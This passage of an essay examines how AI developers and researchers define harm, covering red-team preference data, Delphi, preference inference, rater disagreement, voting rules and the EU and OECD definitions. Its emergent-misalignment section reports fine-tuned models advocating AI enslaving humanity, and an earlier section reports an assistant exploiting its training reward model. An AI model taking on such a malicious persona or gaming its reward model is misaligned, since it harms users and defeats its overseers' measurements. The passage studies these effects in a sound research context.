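Bai and colleagues mostly let workers use their own understanding of harm, but gave some guidance. Their instructions, headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", asked workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, which groups rudeness with danger. In a message to a selected group of workers, the researchers suggested asking for tips on getting away with a bank robbery. They also told this group to treat wrong answers about important information as harmful, or at least those that sounded confident, and discussed difficult cases with them as they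 came up.

The researchers also decided whose understanding of harm to use. They selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. At the time of this selection, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

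The training still worked by the workers' standard. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, which remained very helpful. But a model trained on people's choices also learns their mistakes. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. On a test written by researchers, the preference model gave a much higher score to a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections than to an honest "I don't know".

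Training an assistant to earn high scores can make such errors worse. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their data in half and training a preference model on each half. They trained an assistant to score well with one model and used the other to check the results. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher ones. Some of the assistant's apparent improvement therefore came from peculiarities of the model used in training.

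### Delphi

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that behaved acceptably, and did not ask it to judge right and wrong. The Allen Institute for AI had tried to build a system that made such judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. A user typed a description and received a short verdict. Delphi judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

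Delphi's verdicts matched people's judgements on 92.8% of examples that it had not seen in training. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, and 79.5% for the later GPT-4. These figures probably overstate Delphi's advantage in moral knowledge. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some sample judgements, so its original score was low partly because the prompt had not made clear what sort of answer was expected.

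Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple ones. When a detail made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's judgement always shifted the same way. This is relevant to McDowell's doubt that an outsider could predict how a community will apply a word like "brave" to new cases. Delphi had no moral feelings, but it could extend the pattern in people's judgements to cases of this kind. McDowell might reply that 1.7 million examples had given it something close to an insider's view.

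Other results were much less impressive. Soon after Delphi went online in October 2021, users got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 and $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and objected that the spending was wasteful only at $15 billion. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

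Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project of learning ethical judgements from text, partly because the data mix moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. A designer could not use a system that calls both harm and wrongdoing "bad" to tell them apart.

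Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging people's opinions cannot produce an ethical system, because ethics develops through argument and dissent. A Delphi trained on majority opinion in a slave-owning society could have scored well by approving of slavery. Jiang and colleagues can answer that they set out to predict the judgements of a particular group, mostly educated white Americans, without endorsing them. But users saw "It's wrong" rather than a prediction about a group, and Talat and colleagues hold that giving such a verdict is a normative act whatever the system's builders intended. This seems right about the website, though its builders could fix the problem by changing the output to "most of our participants would call this wrong".

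Jiang and colleagues also used standards other than their participants' judgements. To test Delphi for bias, they combined 213 social groups with 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everybody has all these rights and counted any disagreement as an error. The error rate was 1.3%, and fell to 0.2% when they changed the wording to say that people *should* have the rights. They then collected extra judgements on topics where users had found mistakes, and built another version that combines learned verdicts with written moral rules.

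Developers of assistants have also moved away from relying on workers' unaided judgement. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces human judgements about harm with those of a language model that follows written principles. People now mostly take their moral questions to general-purpose assistants, whose developers combine human comparisons with written rules and judgements by other models.

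### Why choices do not reveal what people want

All these methods treat people's choices as evidence of what they value. But even knowing all of someone's choices would not be enough to work out their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and give an example from poker.

In a poker game, Alice must decide whether to call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing cards, or to fold and give up the hand. She holds a full house, which only four tens can beat, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold gives him four tens. But Bob has been betting very confidently, and if she judges by that, she thinks there is a 90% chance that he has them. Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Suppose that calling will win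 or lose her £100, ignoring the money already on the table.

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She judges by the cards | Calls, expecting to win nearly £100 | Folds |
| She judges by Bob's confidence | Folds | Calls, expecting to lose £80 |

When Alice calls in a poker game with Bob, an observer can explain her choice by saying that she wants the money and trusts the odds, or that she wants Bob to have the money and trusts her reading of him. These goals are opposites, but either can explain her choice when combined with a suitable account of how she thinks.

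The observer could watch her play again with Bob's cards face up. In practice this would probably reveal what she wanted, but only if the observer assumes that she wants the same thing in both games and does not systematically choose the opposite of what she wants. Without such assumptions, more observations do not help.

To prove this, Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A *reward function* R gives the value of each action to that person in each situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The person's *policy*, π, is their behaviour in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) explains the policy if p(R) = π.

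The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can be a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. For example, someone who puts sugar in her tea every morning might like sugar, or she might hate it and make the same mistake every day.

The second explanation seems ridiculous, but preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour does not rule out ridiculous ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Each needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code, and no explanation can be much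 shorter, since any explanation must be enough to generate the behaviour.

Simplicity does not even separate a goal from its opposite. Take a sensible explanation of Alice's behaviour, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before choosing. Her behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, but she now wants the opposite of everything she wanted before. (The result assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. One could invent a language that gives the sensible explanation a one-character name.)

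Armstrong and Mindermann also think the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to distinguish a person's mistakes from her aims in great detail. They argue for this at length but do not prove it.

### Where the missing assumption comes from

Yet people work out every day what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They compare this with David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

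In about 44,000 comparisons in Anthropic's harm data, workers read two replies and clicked on the more harmful one. For a question about robbing a bank, that might be the reply with the better advice. Someone who saw only the clicks might conclude that the workers approved of crime and abuse. The engineers knew that they had asked for the more harmful reply, so they trained the preference model to give it the lower score. If they had treated the clicks as approval, the assistant would have learned to favor harmful replies.

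The formula 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) rests on another normative assumption, that workers choose the reply they think better, apart from random errors that become rarer as the difference between the replies grows. It works well for a worker who occasionally clicks the wrong reply, but not for one who is regularly impressed by fluent nonsense, because training then treats the mistake as a preference. Someone has to decide that fluency is misleading the worker, as Bai and colleagues did when they called the inaccurate reply about elections worse.

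When a language model does the judging, the assumptions about harm often appear in its prompt. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for judging whether a response is harmful, with three considerations: whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care". By the second, helping a dissident print a banned newspaper counts as harmful. The prompt also calls for overall judgement, so the model might still decide that this help is not harmful, but its decision depends on how other people trained it.

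The theorem does not rule out learning from people, because engineers can assume much more about them than it does. Some assumptions are hardly controversial, such as that someone who screams when burned does not want to be burned. But the theorem shows that collecting more choices cannot replace these assumptions. If the family and the hospital each trained a system on examples they had labelled themselves, each system could predict its trainer's labels perfectly, and the two could still disagree about the missed tumour.

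### When training on bad code produces bad answers elsewhere

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, modern language models can get normative assumptions from the enormous amount of text they learn from, in which people describe each other's aims, excuse mistakes and condemn cruelty. A model might therefore acquire a general category of bad conduct without anybody defining one, and an experiment that went wrong provides some of the best evidence for this.

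In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity.

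The controls help to explain what the model had learned. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so more programming training was not enough to cause it. In another control, the assistant supplied insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and this largely prevented the effect. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it and did not know it was insecure, not on the code alone.

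*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) emphasises that such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, even though its answers to open questions have become worse. This suggests that the training did not simply remove the model's safeguards. The paper also reports that other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They found it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and needed only a very small adjustment to the model.

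Betley and colleagues suggested that the training teaches the model to act as a malicious character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) calls this explanation vague and cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the trained task. If a model already represents bad conduct in general, learning to behave badly everywhere may require a simpler change than learning to behave badly only in code.

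*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the idea that the model adopts a role, using an experiment that involved no further training. Researchers put eight pieces of bad advice into a model's prompt, presenting the same advice either as the assistant's answers to earlier users or as documents. They then asked 64 unrelated questions, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples. With bad financial advice, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, compared with 0.7% when it appeared as documents. With bad sports advice, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. So harmful material in the prompt was not enough to change the model's answers unless it was presented as the assistant's own behaviour.

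### One kind of badness, or a pattern in what people write

These experiments could be taken to show that different kinds of bad conduct have something real in common. Models trained on bad code and models trained on bad medical advice give similar answers, which would make sense if both kinds of training taught the same thing. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes further support from Soligo and colleagues, who found similar patterns of internal activity in separately trained models and could use them to suppress bad answers in other models.

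The misalignment that follows narrow training varies between models and between questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models and 13 sets of training data, and measured 8 kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. They also warn that the rates in most studies depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold, and that some of what is counted as misalignment may be a loss of ability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict which of its answers would later be bad. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already had.

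*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments reproduced the effect, and a few good examples then seemed to reverse it almost at once. But this apparent reversal depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign a model. A model with a clear concept of badness should not have been so sensitive to length. The basic effect has appeared in too many models to dismiss as an accident, but the evidence that they contain a single, stable category of badness is much weaker.

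Even a stable category might only reflect how people write. Villains in films often have facial scars, so a model trained on film scripts might associate scars with cruelty. If training it to describe scars made it crueller, that would not show that scars are a form of wickedness. Similarly, people who sabotage strangers' software may often write other unpleasant things, and a model could learn that the two often occur together without learning why.

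Someone who believes in the unity of badness could answer that people write about sabotage and cruelty together because they really have something in common. This is more plausible than the link with scars. Insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless financial advice can all leave a trusting person worse off, and the control with the security class suggests that models are sensitive to whether the user's trust has been abused. One could test this by training models on conduct that breaks a taboo but hurts nobody, and on conduct that hurts people through honest error. If only abuses of trust made a model's other answers worse, that would suggest its category of bad behaviour tracked more than general disapproval.

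But a category based on abuse of trust would be closer to bad intention than to harm. The prescribing system harmed the patient who had a rare allergic reaction without abusing anyone's trust. Most of the disputed cases also lack bad intention. Nobody meant to hurt the patient with the missed tumour, and Batman's heart attack involved no intention at all. Even a model that could recognise every villain in literature would have no basis for choosing between the family's baseline and the hospital's.

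## Whose values decide what counts as harm

Anyone who trains a model on human judgements has to choose whose judgements to use, and people often judge the same material differently. In one exchange, a person told a chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the person got back. Of the 104 Americans who rated it, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

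The exchange belongs to DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that researchers at Google and two British universities built to record disagreement instead of averaging it away. Most such collections have three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had 123 people rate every conversation in one set of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke the chatbot into bad replies, then discarded the ratings of 19 who seemed careless. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, and the researchers counted the rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes". About a third of the verdicts were unsafe, just over 60% were safe, and the rest were unsure.

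A safety specialist had also labelled each of these conversations and disagreed with the majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the specialist said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Replacing specialists with a public vote would therefore have made a company's standard laxer for these conversations. The specialists may have been stricter partly because they write the guidelines for raters and know what these are meant to catch. "Unsafe" was also a wider category than "harmful", since the questions covered promoting brands and taking sides in politics as well as danger.

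Homan and colleagues analysed these ratings together with ratings of 990 other conversations by people in the United States and India. Despite the lynching example, they found no clear overall difference between ethnic groups after allowing for gender, age and education. When they considered ethnicity and gender together, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Some of the groups were very small (ten raters were Indigenous), so these results need repeating. The subject of the material matters too. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected judgements of AI-generated images, found that Black raters agreed more closely with policy-based assessments when the issue was bias.

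Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing. Participants rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. The ratings measure what people liked, not necessarily what they thought harmless. For example, participants marked answers down for refusing to engage, though a refusal may be the safer answer.

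### Facts, severity and whether it is harm at all

Suppose Tom, a healthy adult, asks an assistant for a day-by-day plan for a week-long water fast. Three raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, are deciding whether the plan would be harmful. Only Ana's view depends mainly on what will happen. She expects Tom to collapse, and a doctor might be able to tell her how likely that is. Ben expects Tom to feel weak and wretched all week but thinks this is too minor to matter. Carla expects the same and thinks it would be awful, but she doesn't regard hardship that an adult chooses for self-discipline as a harm.

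More information can help with disagreements about facts. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Harmonics* that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public record of things that have gone wrong with AI, often rate the severity of the same incident differently because they lack complete information. Some of these differences would presumably disappear if the curators learned how many people an error had affected.

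Others would remain, because people can agree about which harms are worse and still disagree about how bad they are. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four annotators ranked categories of harm almost identically, yet one annotator's typical rating was 2 and another's was 4. Each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. When they labelled a model's responses as harmful or safe, they disagreed about 143 of 525. A fifth person decided these cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. The share of harmful responses was 17.5% among those the annotators had agreed on and 23.6% across all 525. People in different countries can also rank harms differently. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries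 and found significant variation in which kinds of content they considered more severe.

Disagreements like Carla's are the hardest to resolve with evidence. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, explain that one widely used classification of harms from AI includes "representational harms", such as reinforcing a stereotype about a group. Someone who accepts the counterfactual comparative account would ask which person the stereotype had left worse off. A defender of the category could answer that being demeaned is bad for people whether or not they lose a job over it. The two could agree about what happened and still disagree about whether it was a harm.

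Some apparent disagreements are mistakes about the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines conflicting labels from language models acting as annotators. Sometimes an annotator seemed to be judging the user's question instead of the answer. In other cases the policy was unclear, for instance about requests framed as hypothetical. In others, the annotators seemed to have different views about sexual content. Clearer instructions would fix the mistakes and perhaps the unclear policy, but not the different views.

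But carelessness cannot explain all the disagreement. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 Americans each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. A system that accounted for individual raters predicted these ratings significantly better than one that predicted a consensus, which would be surprising if people had differed only because they clicked at random. Experts do not always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether AI-generated replies were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different professional frameworks.

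### Who should be spared

The largest study of moral choices for machines, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), addressed a different problem, that of a self-driving car whose brakes fail and which will kill somebody whether it stays on course or swerves. Players of an online game, the Moral Machine, chose what the car should do. The study collected nearly 40 million decisions from well over a million people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of characters on each side, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

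Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Nearly 493,000 players also filled in a survey about themselves, and dividing them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any preference.

Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had an unusually strong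 preference for saving women and a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that Western players were the most inclined to save the larger group.

These players agreed that being run over is a harm but disagreed about who should suffer it, and no definition of harm can settle that disagreement. The results are also an imperfect guide to public opinion. Players volunteered, so they probably overrepresent people who are online and interested in technology, and they knew exactly who would die. Players who thought age should play no part had no option to say so, although they could follow a simple rule such as never swerving.

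Awad and colleagues do not claim that governments should obey the results. In 2017 a German ethics commission recommended that self-driving cars make no distinction by age or other personal features, which clearly conflicts with the players' preference for children. Awad and colleagues think that a government following this recommendation should prepare to explain itself when a car kills a child. How differences between countries should affect a car's design depends on whether right and wrong vary by culture. *The Relativistic Car* points out that if two cultures disagree about an action, a moral relativist can call it right in one and wrong in the other, so a relativist could accept a car that changes its priorities at the border. A universalist would say that one of the two cultures must be mistaken, and would then need to find out which.

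### Harm has been getting wider

Views of what counts as harm differ between generations as well as within them. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts, and gave six examples: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* summarises his account of bullying. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for aggression between children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. Its meaning then spread "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning, workplace bullying and online abuse. It also spread "vertically" to milder behaviour, including acts that were unintentional, happened only once or targeted someone more powerful.

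Either kind of widening could reflect new knowledge. If researchers learn that a humiliating group chat upsets a child as much as a shove in the corridor, calling the chat bullying corrects a factual mistake. Dropping the requirement that bullying be repeated looks more like lowering the threshold of severity. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* describes a further change, in which the victim's perception came to determine whether something was bullying. Under that standard, an assistant helping to write a blunt email to a colleague cannot know whether the email is bullying until the colleague has read it.

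*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common explanations of the growing concern with harm. People on the political left often see it as overdue attention to suffering that earlier generations tolerated, while people on the right often see it as oversensitivity. Both could be right about different cases. The historical record can show that usage changed, but not whether it improved. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* notes that the threshold could in principle move the other way.

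Freezing a definition of harm is risky for an AI company, and so is updating it whenever word usage changes. A definition of bullying from 1975 would not cover a campaign of abuse in a group chat. But if the definition follows usage, whoever influences usage can change the company's rules, even if no one has argued for the change.

### Principles that people could accept for different reasons

The philosopher Iason Gabriel expects people to keep disagreeing about morality. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he therefore asks which principles people with different moral views could each endorse for AI on reflection, rather than which moral theory is true. He considers looking for existing overlap between those views, imagining a choice made behind a "veil of ignorance", and combining people's views through social choice methods such as voting.

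The idea of an overlapping consensus comes from John Rawls. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian can all condemn torture for their own reasons, without first agreeing on a theory. Gabriel suggests that human rights could provide such an overlap. The usual objection is that people can agree on these principles only because they are so general. The family and the hospital could both support a right to health and still disagree about the missed tumour. A defender can reply that ruling out torture and enslavement is valuable even if it leaves the tumour case undecided. This seems right, but it means an overlap will be most useful in cases where people already agree.

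Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, so they cannot favour themselves. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with operable tumours, the hospital's system would miss 50 of the tumours and doctors working alone would miss 100. If the patients don't know whose tumours either would miss, and care only about survival, each of them should choose the system, because it halves the risk of a missed diagnosis. Someone might object that a patient whose tumour the system missed never actually agreed to this. The hospital could answer that the choice was still fair to him, because he would have made it himself before he knew the result.

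Even if that answer succeeds, it supports the hospital's policy but not its definition of harm. People behind the veil of ignorance could choose the system and still agree in advance to count the patients it fails as harmed, and perhaps to compensate them.

### Asking the public

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used a website called Polis to submit statements and vote on one another's, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes in total. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers looked for statements with strong support in both groups, reworded them as principles and used these to train a language model.

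About half of the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles was about as helpful and harmless as one trained on Anthropic's, and less biased on a standard test covering nine social categories. This is encouraging evidence that consulting the public need not make a model worse.

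The method handles disagreement mainly by leaving out disputed principles. Participants were divided over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the final list has no principle on this, although how to answer Tom's request for a fasting plan may depend on one. The organisers also decided which statements to remove and how to reword the rest. They could fairly say that a principle forced through by one group would have been worse than none. But in practice the company or the model then decides the cases that the list doesn't cover.

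It also matters who takes part. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having different samples of 100 Americans choose one language model for everybody. When only men chose, the result suited other people less well. When only White people chose, the average rating across the whole population was higher than with a representative sample, but people who were not White were worse off. An organiser who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White panel.

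A larger and more representative sample would help with this, but not with the underlying disagreement. Kirk and colleagues also found that the most popular model among Americans would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others chosen at random. One response is to give each person their own version, which might work for tone and political opinions but works less well when one person's preference affects someone else. For example, a user who sees nothing wrong with spreading rumours about his neighbour should not be able to change his settings so that the model no longer treats it as harmful.

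### Counting votes

If people still disagree after a consultation, they can vote, but the result may depend on how the votes are counted. Suppose voters must decide whether an assistant should give Tom the plan, offer him only general information about fasting, or refuse. A third of the voters respect his choice and rank the options in that order. Another third are cautious and prefer general information, then refusal, then the plan. The rest think a half-informed fast is the most dangerous kind, so they prefer refusal, then the plan, then general information.

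Two thirds of the voters now prefer the plan to general information, two thirds prefer general information to refusal, and two thirds prefer refusal to the plan. Whichever answer wins, a majority prefers a specific alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems like this can't be avoided in general. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

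The practical problem is that developers may use a voting rule without having chosen one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that ordinary training on human comparisons implicitly combines different people's preferences by a rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an option earns a point from each voter for every other option that the voter ranks below it. Suppose that 60 people rank the plan first, general information second and refusal last, while 40 rank general information first, refusal second and the plan last. The scores are:

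| Answer to Tom | From the 60 | From the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| General information | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Refusal | 0 | 40 | 40 |

General information wins, even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer the plan to it. Without refusal on the list, the plan would have won by 60 to 40. So whoever chooses which replies the raters see can change the result even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

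*Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on the study of voting when they combine human feedback. Arrow's theorem shows that every voting rule has some fault, but a developer can still choose the rule whose fault matters least for the purpose. The Borda count, for instance, tends to favour compromises, which may be what people want from an assistant they all have to share.

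No way of counting votes prevents a majority from choosing something unjust. Moral Machine players favoured people of higher social status, and few ethicists would build that preference into a car. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used Moral Machine answers to study how closely the players followed various ethical theories, but left out status, gender and fitness because the theories draw no distinctions on those grounds. A government could similarly use a list of rights to exclude some preferences before a vote. Its members would then need to agree on the list, which would again require finding an overlap between their moral views.

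A majority can also cause harm unintentionally. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites earlier research in which measures of toxic language did not account for dialect and flagged the speech of minority groups twice as often as other content. People who used those measures to protect minorities from abuse could have silenced them instead.

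### Those who cannot vote

Some of those an AI system could harm, such as babies, people not yet born and animals, cannot take part in any consultation. In the Moral Machine, for example, the strong preference for sparing humans over pets came only from human players. People can represent those who cannot take part, much as a court-appointed guardian represents a young child, and someone representing animals can use evidence about their pain and behaviour. However, whoever appoints a representative has already decided which beings deserve one. No procedure seems able to avoid this, since even a vote on the question requires an earlier decision about who can vote. An imperfect representative is probably still better than none, because she can raise objections that nobody else has an interest in raising.

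Another approach is to list every possible victim and every kind of harm. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, list 66 kinds of harm in 11 categories, and their possible victims include animals, crops, forests and the dead. They acknowledge that any such list contains value judgements, and try to show that their own judgements are widely shared by rating how directly each of 11 ethical theories supports each category. Direct support scores 3, indirect support 2, support only under certain conditions 1, and neutrality 0. They report "strong" or "moderate" consensus for every category, with high statistical significance.

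The significance tests show very little, because they check only whether a category's average score is above zero, and no theory scored zero on anything. Almost any list of things people dislike would pass. The list is more useful as a reminder of what to check. A team testing a hiring system might not have thought about the loss of family and community bonds until they saw it there. But Khan and Prithula define harm as "any adverse effect or damage", and the hospital could not use that definition, or Johansson and Risberg's, to decide whether the missed tumour was a harm.

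### Four definitions in use

Institutions cannot wait for philosophers or voters to agree on what counts as harm, so they choose a definition. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a "serious incident" as one where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of outcome. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, published similar definitions the same year. It calls an event an "AI incident" if the harm has occurred and an "AI hazard" if the event could plausibly lead to such harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec cover the behaviour of particular models.

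| Text | What it lists | What it leaves to judgement | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | What is "serious", and when a system "leads to" an outcome | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU |
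| OECD definitions | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | What could "plausibly" lead to harm | The OECD, whose definitions do not bind anyone |
| Anthropic's constitution | A few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, and factors to weigh in other cases | Most other cases | Anthropic |
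| OpenAI's Model Spec | Ranked rules and categories of restricted content | How the rules apply to a particular request | OpenAI, though developers and users can adjust some defaults |

The EU and the OECD both list harmful outcomes, and their lists are very similar. The main difference is the word "serious", which appears in three of the EU's four entries but not in the OECD's basic definition. A sprained ankle could therefore be an incident under the OECD's definition but not a serious incident under the EU's. Both lists would count an injured animal only as harm to property or the environment, if at all, whereas Anthropic includes the welfare of non-human beings among the values it wants its models to consider.

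The AI Act also bans some manipulative systems, using a counterfactual test. The ban applies where a system distorts people's behaviour so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The Act's articles do not define significant harm. Its preamble mentions sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, but "sufficiently important" is as open to interpretation as "significant". Courts and regulators will have to set the threshold case by case.

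Neither list contains a baseline, so the family and the hospital could still disagree about whether the system "indirectly led to" the patient's death. The law narrows their dispute to the meaning of that phrase, but the hospital could argue that the cancer caused the death and the system merely failed to prevent it.

Anthropic decided to rely mostly on its models' judgement. Apart from the absolute prohibitions, Claude's constitution asks Claude to weigh factors such as how likely and how severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and how much difference Claude's help would make. Anthropic says it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean. Because it does not stipulate a definition of good conduct, the model has to handle whatever is unclear in ordinary usage.

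OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, ranked by its chain of command. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with the Model Spec and made some changes, but OpenAI chose which suggestions to adopt.

### Tom's request under all four

The four texts lead to different kinds of answer about Tom's week-long water fast. Under the AI Act, his request for a plan is not an incident, and giving him the plan is one only if something bad follows. If he faints on the fifth day and breaks his wrist, someone has to decide whether the injury is serious harm to health. Even if it is, the duty to report may not apply, because an ordinary chat assistant is not usually on the Act's list of high-risk systems. However, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents. The Act's ban on manipulation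 seems irrelevant because Tom asked for the plan himself, but it could be relevant if the assistant had talked him into the fast.

Under the OECD's definitions, the plan could be a hazard as soon as the assistant produces it, if it could plausibly lead to injury, and it becomes an incident when he breaks his wrist. Read literally, the definition of a hazard would also cover a great many recipes and exercise programmes. The OECD can tolerate a broad definition because it mainly wants to collect comparable records, and nobody pays a fine when it records an event, but a court awarding damages would need a narrower one.

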